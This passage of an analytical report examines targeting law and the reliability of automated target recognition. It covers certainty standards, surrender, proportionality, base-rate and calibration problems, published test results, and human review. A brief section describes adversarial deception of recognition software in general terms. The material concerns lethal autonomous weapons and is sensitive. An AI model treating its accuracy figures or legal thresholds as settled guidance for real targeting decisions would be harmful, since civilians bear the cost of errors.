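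A military lawyer who had advised commanders on targeting wrote in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War) that targeting almost always involves doubt, and that a lawyer could not now tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the manual's revision had created confusion about how to carry it out.

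The standard also depends on the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening its safeguards. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. These steps don't change what the law requires, but they leave fewer people who can tell a commander that a target needs further checking.

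### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time, not by what investigators find out later. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. He had devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger as it appeared to him could have justified the destruction, even if the real danger did not.

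An honest belief must also be reasonable. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant. A manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts, states the same test in terms of doubt: an attack is unlawful if the doubt would have made a reasonable attacker hold back.

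The deaths of ten civilians in the Kabul strike would not by themselves make the decision to attack unlawful. A court would ask whether the loading of heavy jugs into a car supported the team's belief that it carried a bomb, and whether the team could feasibly have tested that belief during the eight hours it followed the car. The team would find its failure to test the belief harder to defend than the belief itself.

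What the test requires depends on what each person in a battle can see and hear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of the legality of autonomous weapons, contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast jet strafing it. The infantryman can hear a wounded enemy scream and see that he has no weapon. The pilot cannot, so the law does not require the pilot to recognise that the man is out of the fight.

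An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that the worse a weapon's sensors are, the weaker its user's duty seems to be. The duties in Article 57 limit that effect, because a commander who could feasibly have sent or waited for a drone with a better camera cannot use the poor camera as an excuse. Commanders also increasingly get their information through systems that companies own and manage, a concern that *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, in Articles of War, raises about the 2023 revision. If the software shows a commander a box around a truck but not how uncertain the identification was, the commander lacks information that the system could have provided.

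For a weapon that selects its own targets, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the test to the person who launches it. The weapon is not an agent and makes no decisions in the legal sense, so the test depends on what its user could expect it to do. The user therefore has to know how often the software errs and what else in the area it might mistake for a target. That seems right but incomplete, because the duty to call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent means little if nobody is watching at that moment or nobody can reach the weapon.

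### Whether the law contains a number

There are many phrases for the required certainty. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty". A 2013 White House policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty", both about the target and that no non-combatant would be harmed. This policy went beyond what the law requires. None of these phrases is defined as a percentage. The Protocol's drafters left the required level of doubt in Article 50 open, after considering more specific wording. One proposal, from Belgium and Britain, would have protected a person until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act.

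Some scholars have proposed standards for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn, who borrows the ascending standards of proof that American law requires for police searches and other intrusions. Corn would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilians, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. He would require something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from any battlefield. Adil Haque instead sets one minimum for everyone. The attacker must be reasonably convinced that the person is a combatant, and the evidence for this must be reliable enough to support a belief and must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires rises with the danger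 to civilians and falls with the danger of sparing a real enemy.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a fixed threshold. They argue that a more valuable target justifies accepting more uncertainty. A simplified version of the idea shows where it leads. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *V* the value of hitting it if it is, and *H* the harm of hitting it if it is not. The expected value of attacking exceeds the expected harm if

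*p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*).

If killing an innocent person counts as nine times as bad as hitting a minor fighter is good, *p* must exceed 90 per cent. If the suspected fighter is about to ambush a platoon, the value of hitting him, *V*, may be as large as the harm of killing an innocent person, *H*, and *p* need only exceed 50 per cent. Further doubts about the strike reduce *V*. If attacking the ambusher has only an even chance of stopping the ambush, *V* falls by half and the required probability rises to 67 per cent.

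The formula requires too little certainty when a target is very valuable. If *V* is 99 times *H*, it allows an attack on a one per cent chance that a man is the enemy's commander. No reasonable person believes something with a one per cent chance of being true, so the attack would fail the *Galić* test. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulae as mechanical calculations, and they accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack. A sliding scale needs a minimum level of certainty, and Haque's minimum is more useful than a ban on speculation because it also rules out attacks based on real but weak evidence.

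The lack of an official number for how certain a commander must be matters more for software than for people. A commander can be "reasonably certain" without putting a figure on it, but someone has to choose the score above which a program attacks, and the law does not provide one. If the right score depends on who is in danger and how much time there is to check, a setting that was lawful when chosen may be reckless a few hours later.

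### From tanks to raised hands

Some targets are much easier to identify than others. The table ranks the main judgments from easiest to hardest for an attacker who relies on a camera or other sensor.

| Judgment | What appearance shows | What else the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| An object is military by nature, such as an incoming missile or a tank | Nearly everything | Whose it is, and whether destroying it still brings an advantage |
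| A person is a uniformed combatant | The uniform | Whether the person is a medic or chaplain, or is out of the fight |
| An object is military by use, such as a truck or a house | The kind of object | Who is using it, what for, and whether they still are |
| A civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities | Sometimes a weapon and where it points | What the act is for, and whether it is still going on |
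| A person is surrendering or disabled by wounds | Sometimes raised hands, a white flag or an injury | Whether the surrender is genuine, or whether the person can still fight |

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls the first of these "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", and for an incoming missile that is hard to dispute. Tanks are slightly harder to recognise. The article concedes that some anti-tank weapons might attack heavy construction vehicles, and concludes that a commander should consider which vehicles are in the area before using such a weapon. How accurately software recognises missiles or tanks in practice has to be measured.

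The truck and the house are harder because the deciding fact may not be visible. A truck full of shells can look like a truck full of flour. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a house that fighters once used to store weapons. To attack it, a commander needs grounds to think that they still use it or will use it again, and even a perfect image of the house would not provide those grounds. Knowing how the enemy will use a target may not be enough either. A remote bridge that enemy troops are due to cross is not a military objective if destroying it would not hinder them.

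Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in fighting depends on both the act and its purpose. Schmitt and Schauss describe someone digging a hole beside a road, who may be burying a bomb. Ramos makes the same point about a child crouching at the roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting an explosive. A lookout and a man who directs mortar fire by mobile phone can both be taking a direct part, though each may look like someone making a call. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that a cautious program would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence, and would attack only those visibly using weapons against its own side or against protected people. Such a program would spare many innocent people but miss most lookouts and bomb-layers, and an army under attack would be tempted to loosen it.

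No sensor can resolve who is a lawful target in an armed group. Members often wear no uniform, so states have to infer membership from things like the work a person does for the group, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security explains. Lawyers disagree about which work counts. Schmitt and Schauss, along with many states, hold that any member is a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross limits this to members with a continuous combat role. The first view lets an attacker strike the group's cook at any time, but the second allows this only while the cook is fighting. A program would need one of these views built in before it could classify the cook.

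### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and anyone unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the first long treatment of surrender to autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that machines can tell a tank from a civilian truck. He argues that surrender is harder to recognise because the machine must identify what people are doing as well as what they are. It has to see, perhaps through smoke, that a soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands.

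Surrender signals also vary between countries and kinds of unit, so Sparrow thinks recognising surrender ultimately means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. Some people fake the signal, which is a war crime if they use it to kill or capture an enemy who has lowered their guard. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise them whenever it appears and resume firing once it has gone, but if it is trained to discount the gesture, it will kill people who are really surrendering.

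*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law does not require an attacker to guess at intentions, because the person surrendering has to make the intention clear. The recognised signals are mostly simple and visible: soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. The article adds that some weapons already recognise such patterns. This answers much of Sparrow's point about intentions, at least for a lone soldier in the open. It does not help with faked or unfamiliar signals, or with a missile that finds vehicles by radar and cannot detect a white flag on a turret.

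Sparrow offers three possible standards for how well a machine would have to perform: the actual record of human soldiers, what we could expect of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. The first appeals to people who mainly want fewer wrongful deaths, since a machine that did better than careless soldiers would save lives. The second appeals to those who think an army owes a surrendering enemy the same care whether it sends a soldier or a robot. Sparrow does not choose between them, but in 2015 he expected that machines might not meet even the first for some time.

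Sparrow also considers ways around the problem, but thinks that none fully succeeds. An army could require human permission for every attack, but the weapon would then be useless without a radio link. It could let the weapon attack only people who are firing, but enemy troops would stop firing whenever it came near, and would be entitled to. Every unit could carry a beacon to signal surrender, or armies could keep such weapons to places like the deep sea.

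Sparrow's most useful distinction is between weapons on a tight leash and weapons on a long one. A drone that loses its link 12 seconds before impact is on a tight leash. Its target has barely any time to surrender, and the drone is no worse than an artillery shell at noticing a surrender. A drone like the V2U, which may search for targets by itself, is on a long leash. Soldiers could see it coming and put down their weapons, and it might attack them anyway. Even a drone that noticed their surrender could not take them prisoner. Sparrow points out that they could lawfully rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if nobody came to collect them, which might lead armies to distrust every surrender to a machine.

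### Weighing lives against advantage

Even if the attacker has identified everyone and everything correctly, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article assumes that the command centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. It concludes that proportionality permits either weapon, but that the attacker must choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

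The article assumes the figure of 20, which is the entire proportionality judgment. A better camera would not have produced that figure. Software could count the people in the building and estimate how many would die. But the number of deaths that destroying the command centre would justify depends on a forecast of what its loss would do to the enemy this week, and on a moral judgment about how much a civilian life counts against that.

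The article also considers the objection that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. It replies that the commander has directed both weapons at the same lawful target, the command centre. That reply works here because the commander could lawfully have destroyed the whole building, but it would not work if the commander sent the same drone to hunt soldiers along a busy street, where no single military objective covers everyone the drone might shoot.

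### A rifle near a village

In a hypothetical civil war, a drone's camera shows a man with a rifle on a path 300 metres from a village. He wears ordinary clothes, and the software correctly labels him "person with rifle". The commander is not allowed to attack on these facts, because the man could be carrying the gun for protection, as many civilians do in lawless places. Each row below adds one fact to this scene, and the label would stay the same in most rows.

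| Added fact | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| He is wearing the enemy's uniform | He is a lawful target, even if the rifle is on his back |
| He is walking towards the camp of an armed group | This suggests membership but does not establish it |
| Informants and intercepted calls identify him as one of the group's fighters | He is probably a lawful target, even on the Red Cross's view |
| He is the group's cook and carries the rifle only for protection | He is a lawful target on the American view but not on the Red Cross's |
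| He fires at a passing patrol | He is a lawful target while he does so, whoever he is |
| He fires at a wild dog | He remains a civilian |
| He lays the rifle on the ground and raises his hands to the patrol | The patrol may not attack him |
| He is a known fighter, but three children are walking beside him | He is still a lawful target, but the commander must try to spare the children and may have to let him go |

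The time available matters as much as any of these facts. If the drone can circle for another hour and no troops are near, the commander can feasibly find out more, and firing now would be hard to defend. If a patrol will come round the bend in one minute and the man has just knelt behind a wall with the rifle pointing at the path, the commander may have to decide based on what the camera shows.

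## What automated target recognition can tell apart

The label "person with rifle" in this example comes from automated target recognition, software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes. How far a commander can rely on such a label depends on how often the software errs and what share of the objects in view are real targets.

### From an image to a score

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A recogniser puts these numbers through millions of multiplications and additions and produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes and typed labels, instead of writing rules such as "a tank has a turret and tracks". They run the program on these images and, after each error, adjust its internal settings slightly so that the correct class would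 have scored higher. Training one algorithm for Project Maven might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project.

Many current recognisers descend from YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a 2016 design in which one network predicts bounding boxes and class probabilities from the whole image at once. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) credits this design with making detection fast enough for real-time use.

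In many recognisers, the last step turns raw scores into percentages. For example, a program trained only to recognise tanks, trucks and cars might give a vehicle raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for those classes. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum. This gives 84 per cent for tank, 11 per cent for truck and 4 per cent for car. The percentages for a haystack also have to add up to 100, so unless the developers have added a class for "none of these", the program may label the haystack a tank with a high percentage.

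Radar recognition follows the same steps. A synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes it receives along an aircraft's flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but it shows a tank as a patch of bright spots that few people could identify without training.

Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which the software raises an alarm or the weapon fires. With a higher threshold, the system spares more harmless people but misses more real targets. Only better software or a sharper camera can reduce both kinds of error at once.

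### When targets are rare

Suppose a drone watches a town square with 1,000 people in it, 20 of them fighters. Its software flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28 per cent, are right. The software errs on just one person in twenty in either group, but there are so many more civilians that its false positives outnumber its correct alarms. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of real targets among everything the sensor sees), *d* for the share of targets the software detects and *f* for the share of non-targets it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is then

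*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same software would raise 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. A developer who tests the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could honestly report that figure to a commander, but only 28 per cent of its alarms in the square would be right.

For 95 per cent of the alarms in the square to be right, the software could flag only one civilian along with its 19 fighters. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, about one-fiftieth of the 5 per cent in the example. Raising the threshold could achieve this rate, but the software would then miss more fighters. If the scores of fighters and civilians follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 12 of the 20 fighters.

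A second look can help, but usually less than it would if its errors were independent of the first look's. With independent errors, the system would flag about 18 fighters and two or three civilians both times, and 88 per cent of those alarms would be right. But a broom that resembles a rifle in one frame of video will probably resemble one in the next, so evidence of another kind, such as an intercepted call, helps more than another minute of the same video.

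Accuracy, the figure developers quote most often, does not show any of this. The software classifies 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, so it is 95 per cent accurate. A program that labelled everyone a civilian would be 98 per cent accurate and find no fighters. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on software that screens online content, makes the same point about terrorist propaganda, which is so rare that a program could reach 99.9 per cent accuracy by never flagging anything. The report recommends precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of targets found).

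Very low false-positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a model that recognises surface-to-air missile sites in aerial images, and tests it for false alarms on 100 civilian images. Even if a model made no errors on 100 such images, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 civilian images without an error, all showing places similar to where the army means to use the software.

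### Recent tests on military vehicles

Some of the most informative public tests come from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and its partners in a European defence project. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. A user types in class names, and the model picks the one that best matches the picture. The model needs no special training on military vehicles, which is useful because labelled pictures of these vehicles are scarce.

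The test had 18 classes, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, with about 50 public photographs of each. The best model named 88.5 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Most of the photographs were sharp and centred on the vehicle. The researchers then covered growing parts of each picture with grey bars, or with small streaks and dots that imitated rain and snow. Another model, which had scored 81 per cent on the clean pictures, lost about 22 percentage points when bars covered 80 per cent of the picture, but about 60 points when imitation rain covered the same area. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, such as a wheel or part of a turret, while rain breaks up every piece.

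Extra training on the 18 classes raised a weaker model's accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent. Van Woerden and colleagues warn that it also made the model less robust, because in simulated snow the model kept on average only 36 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with 54 per cent before the training. By those figures, its average accuracy in snow still rose slightly, from about 30 to 32 per cent. Nearly all of the training's benefit disappeared in snow, so a buyer who saw only the clean score would expect a far better product.

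In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested the model that had scored 81 per cent on footage of the war in Ukraine. They cropped 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos and asked the model to sort them into broad classes, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third, and the researchers attribute the differences to video quality. An average of the three would be little use to a commander, who has to know which kind of video the drone is sending at that moment. The task was also easier than a real one because the model did not have to find the vehicles first.

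Finding targets is harder. Liezenga and colleagues, including researchers from arms makers such as Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that the detectors could not have seen in training. The footage, from a military site in France and a snowy test ground in Norway, showed people, tanks, other armoured vehicles and civilian cars. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle".

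The best detector scored 29.3 per cent on average precision. This is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, averaged over all possible thresholds, not the share of objects it found. A box counts as right if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the area the two cover together. On a stricter version that also requires closer overlaps, no detector reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, meaning those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. If a seven-metre vehicle is 32 pixels long, a one-metre rifle is less than five pixels long, which leaves very little detail to distinguish it from an object of similar shape, such as a mop.

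Some of the errors that lower the stricter score would hardly matter to an operator. For example, models trained on civilian pictures sometimes left the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank. A T-72 is about 7 metres long without its gun and 9.5 metres with it, so from the side, a box that leaves out the barrel overlaps the correct one by about 73 per cent. That passes the looser test but fails half of the levels in the stricter one. The detectors did much better on large objects, and every detector that the team used without extra training scored at least 58 per cent on large images of people, even on the strict measure.

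None of these detectors had been trained on military footage, and the study concludes that such training is still crucial. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded army can achieve with its own data, but they do show what a small force gets if it puts a free detector on a drone. The study also merged tanks and family cars into one class, and notes that a person would have to judge the threat from any detected vehicle.

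Larger vision-language models can describe a whole scene. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, note that these models recognise objects in varied conditions but struggle to locate them in the image. They propose using a separate detector to draw boxes around the objects and the larger model to name what is inside each box. For a weapon, the location matters as much as the name, because a model can correctly report that an image contains a tank and an ambulance without identifying which object is the tank.

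### Project Maven and human analysts

Maven's first combat trial took place in the Middle East in December 2017. After a week, its software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2024 Bloomberg reported much lower accuracy for tanks. According to a summary by the news aggregator Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, gives the same figures for Maven and specifies that the 60 per cent was for good weather.

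Both accounts seem to come from the same report, so they do not confirm each other. They also don't show that Maven got worse after 2017, because picking out tanks in mixed imagery is a different task from labelling people and buildings in video from one type of drone. The comparison with soldiers lacks two important numbers: how well the soldiers did in snow, and how often Maven or the soldiers labelled something a tank when it was not. Without a false-positive rate, a detection rate is little help in judging how far to trust an alarm, as the town square example shows.

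The claim that snow caused recognition problems is credible. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book describes algorithms that struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen that they considered fit for use in Ukraine.

Maven has probably improved since 2024, although it is hard to tell by how much. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among the agency's successes, but gives no figures. If humans still identify 84 per cent of tanks correctly, a model that matched them would misidentify or overlook about one tank in six.

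The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven's main military tester, has measured the software every 90 days since 2020 and found an improvement each time, General Cogbill told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. In the procedure he described, someone stands over an analyst as the software labels a tank, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. This can reveal false positives but would not reveal tanks the software failed to label. The NGA has also begun to accredit outside companies' recognition models through a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accreditation would be more useful to a commander if it came with error rates for each kind of terrain and weather.

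### Unfamiliar conditions

Snow is one example of a general problem. A recogniser learns whatever separated the classes in its training images, and some of those differences may not hold elsewhere. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a test of an experimental program that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. The program did well at first, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time. This figure rests only on Simpson's remarks, and he did not give the number of images, so it is better evidence that such drops happen than of how large they usually are.

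Standard tests can hide the problem by keeping conditions nearly constant. Much research on radar recognition uses MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses a version with ten types of vehicle and one simple geometric shape. The training images were taken at an angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. Both sets contain the same individual vehicles, as their serial numbers show. A program could do very well on such a test and still fail on another T-72 with different equipment on its hull, or at the angle where the Air Force's program failed.

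Infrared detection gives a more extreme example. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one detector on four sets of images, adding satellite images of tiny ships to the usual collections. It measured how well the pixels the detector marked overlapped with the real targets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on three of the sets but only 0.001 on the fourth, so it failed almost completely in that new setting.

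Training on more varied data can reduce one weakness in a detector, but the wrong data can create another. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on images taken by civilian drones over Chinese cities. The table shows average precision on the military footage before and after this training.

| Detector | From the air, before | From the air, after | From the ground, before | From the ground, after |
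|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| YOLO-World | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| D-FINE | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| RT-DETR | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |

Every detector improved on aerial footage and got worse on ground footage. Some of this difference may be due to location rather than camera angle, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. Still, an army that retrained its drones' software and then installed the same update on its ground robots could make the robots worse at detecting targets without noticing.

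Militaries also have more trouble than car companies getting the right training images, because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every side and in every season. Developers therefore make artificial images from real ones, and some try to detect unfamiliar conditions automatically. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines tools that warn when overhead images differ from the training data, and measures how well and how quickly they work. Speed matters because a warning may be useless if it arrives after a drone has begun its dive.

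Alblas and colleagues use a method for finding weak spots in target recognition software before anyone uses it. The method sorts test images by their surroundings so that developers can see if errors cluster in, say, muddy forest. It picked out artificial disturbances in pictures of dogs, but with military vehicles its descriptions of different clusters overlapped. They conclude that the method could speed up human testing but cannot yet replace it. No test can cover every possible image, because the number is practically unlimited.

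### Confidence and accuracy

Simpson was most worried that the Air Force program's stated confidence stayed at 90 per cent while its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Engineers call a program "calibrated" if its confidence matches its record, so that it correctly identifies 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 90 per cent. Users can work with a weak but calibrated program because they know when to look for other evidence. A badly calibrated one is more dangerous because a 90 per cent threshold no longer keeps out doubtful targets. A commander who wanted to be 90 per cent sure and trusted the Air Force program's scores would have fired with about a 25 per cent chance that the target was correctly identified.

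Simpson fairly blamed training on the wrong data rather than the algorithm, but the way recognisers compute their scores also contributes. The percentages in the haystack example compare the classes with one another, not how unusual the object is. A strange object can therefore score higher than a familiar one seen in poor light.

Calibration can also fail when the images look exactly like those in training. In the test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, an alarm had a 95 per cent chance of being right. In the square, the same alarm has a 28 per cent chance, because fighters are rarer there. The images don't reveal the proportion of fighters in an area, so someone has to estimate it from other intelligence and correct the scores. That estimate may be little better than a guess in a town the army has just reached.

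Researchers are working on better-calibrated software. The US Army has trained neural networks to assign high confidence to results that are likely to be correct, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats warning users about ambiguous or low-confidence results as part of reliability. Such warnings would help a weapon follow the legal rule on doubt, but the weapon would also miss more real targets, which a force under fire may not accept.

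### Deliberate deception

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but in war the enemy also tries to cause them. Camouflage and dummy tanks have long deceived people, and recognition software can also be fooled by things that would not fool a person. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Lohn, Khan and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes attacks that use a network's internal settings to calculate changes to an input that make the network misclassify it. A well-known demonstration used a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern.

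A trick that fools target-recognition software in the laboratory may not work in the field. The deceiver needs to know a good deal about the software, and the trick has to work despite changes in distance, light and angle. But armies capture each other's drones, and a drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its software on board, where the captor can examine it. All drones with the same software also share its weaknesses, whereas two human sentries may well not fall for the same disguise.

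Deception makes test results less reliable. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is an average over the test images, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the software does worst. Defense One similarly concluded from Simpson's account that if badly chosen data can mislead a program by accident, an adversary may be able to do it on purpose.

### Where recognition works well

Accuracy is rising. In the test by van Woerden and colleagues, the three original CLIP models, a family first released in 2021, correctly identified between 31 and 35 per cent of the vehicles. A newer model of similar size identified 70.5 per cent, and the largest identified 88.5 per cent. The largest was also the most robust to simulated rain and snow. It had 1.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is small by the standards of late 2026, so further gains seem likely. An objection based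 only on today's error rates could be out of date within a few years.

Programs can already match people on narrow tasks with clear images. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), a small program classified objects in satellite images, such as helicopters and parking lots, with 96.4 per cent accuracy, against about 94 per cent for a human labeller. This shows that software can easily tell apart a few distinct shapes seen from above, but not that it beats professionals, because the labeller was not a trained analyst.

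The share of alarms that are right can depend as much on the setting as on the software. Suppose a drone watches a road behind enemy lines where 45 of 50 vehicles are military. Its software detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilian ones, so it performs worse than the software in the square. On average it would still flag 40.5 military vehicles and only 0.5 civilian ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be right.

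People misidentify targets too. If the Bloomberg figures are right, soldiers got about one tank in six wrong. In Kabul, a team misjudged a car for eight hours. Ramos wants to keep the decision with people, but he grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome on the day his platoon shot its own men. Demanding perfection from software but not from soldiers therefore needs a justification.

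A lower error rate can still mean more errors if the software also increases the number of attacks. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day and misidentifies 16 of them. With better software, it strikes 1,000 a day and misidentifies 5 per cent. The number of wrong strikes rises from 16 to 50 a day, even though the error rate falls by more than two thirds. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra strikes achieve and who dies in the wrong ones.

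### Legal status

More accurate recognition helps only if the label establishes whether a target may lawfully be attacked, and often it does not. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so identifying a tank's type perfectly does not establish whose tank it is. The problem is worse for people. Suppose that 100 men in a district carry rifles, and that 20 of them are fighters while the others are civilians guarding their homes and flocks. A flawless rifle detector would correctly flag all 100 as armed, but 80 of them would be civilians.

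The town square example generously assumed that software could detect "fighters" at all. To train the software, developers would need pictures of people whom someone had already labeled as fighters or civilians. If analysts chose those labels by watching the same kind of video, the software would learn to reproduce their guesses, including their mistakes. A test against the same labels would count those repeated mistakes as correct answers. If nobody had investigated the strike on Ahmadi's car, the car could have entered such a dataset as a correctly identified threat.

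Ordinary objects pose a similar difficulty. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critique of military research funding, asks how far even object recognition has been solved in war when the object is a box rather than a tank. A program might learn to recognise boxes and jugs very reliably, but in Kabul the important fact was what the jugs contained, and the video did not show that.

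## How much a human approval adds

Armies usually answer doubts about recognition software by saying that a person approves each target. That person protects civilians only by rejecting targets that the software got wrong, so the value of the approval depends on how many of those errors the person catches.

### The value of a second opinion

In the town square example, software watches 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Suppose a reviewer examines all 68 alarms and approves 95 per cent of the correct ones. The result depends on how many of the 49 mistaken alarms the reviewer approves.

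| Review | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Reviewer passes 10% of the errors | 18 | 5 | 79% |
| Reviewer passes 60% of the errors | 18 | 29 | 38% |

Both reviewers could truthfully report that a person had approved every target, but the second would have approved 24 more civilians.

To compare reviewers in general, write *k* for the share of correct alarms a reviewer approves and *m* for the share of mistaken ones. The odds that an approved target is a fighter are then

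(odds that an alarm is right) × *k* / *m*.

The odds that an alarm is correct start at 19 to 49. The first reviewer's approval multiplies them by 9.5, and the second's by about 1.6. Approval from a reviewer who rejects half of all alarms at random leaves the odds unchanged, so a high rejection rate does not prove that anyone is checking properly.

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, which is optimistic. Someone who would mistake one civilian in ten for a fighter in an ordinary crowd will probably do worse with these 49, because the software has picked out the civilians who look most like fighters. Knowing what the software concluded can also sway the reviewer's judgment.

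### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendation. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In the square, acting on a wrong recommendation kills civilians, while relying on the alarms means missing the one fighter the software did not flag, because the reviewer sees only the alarms.

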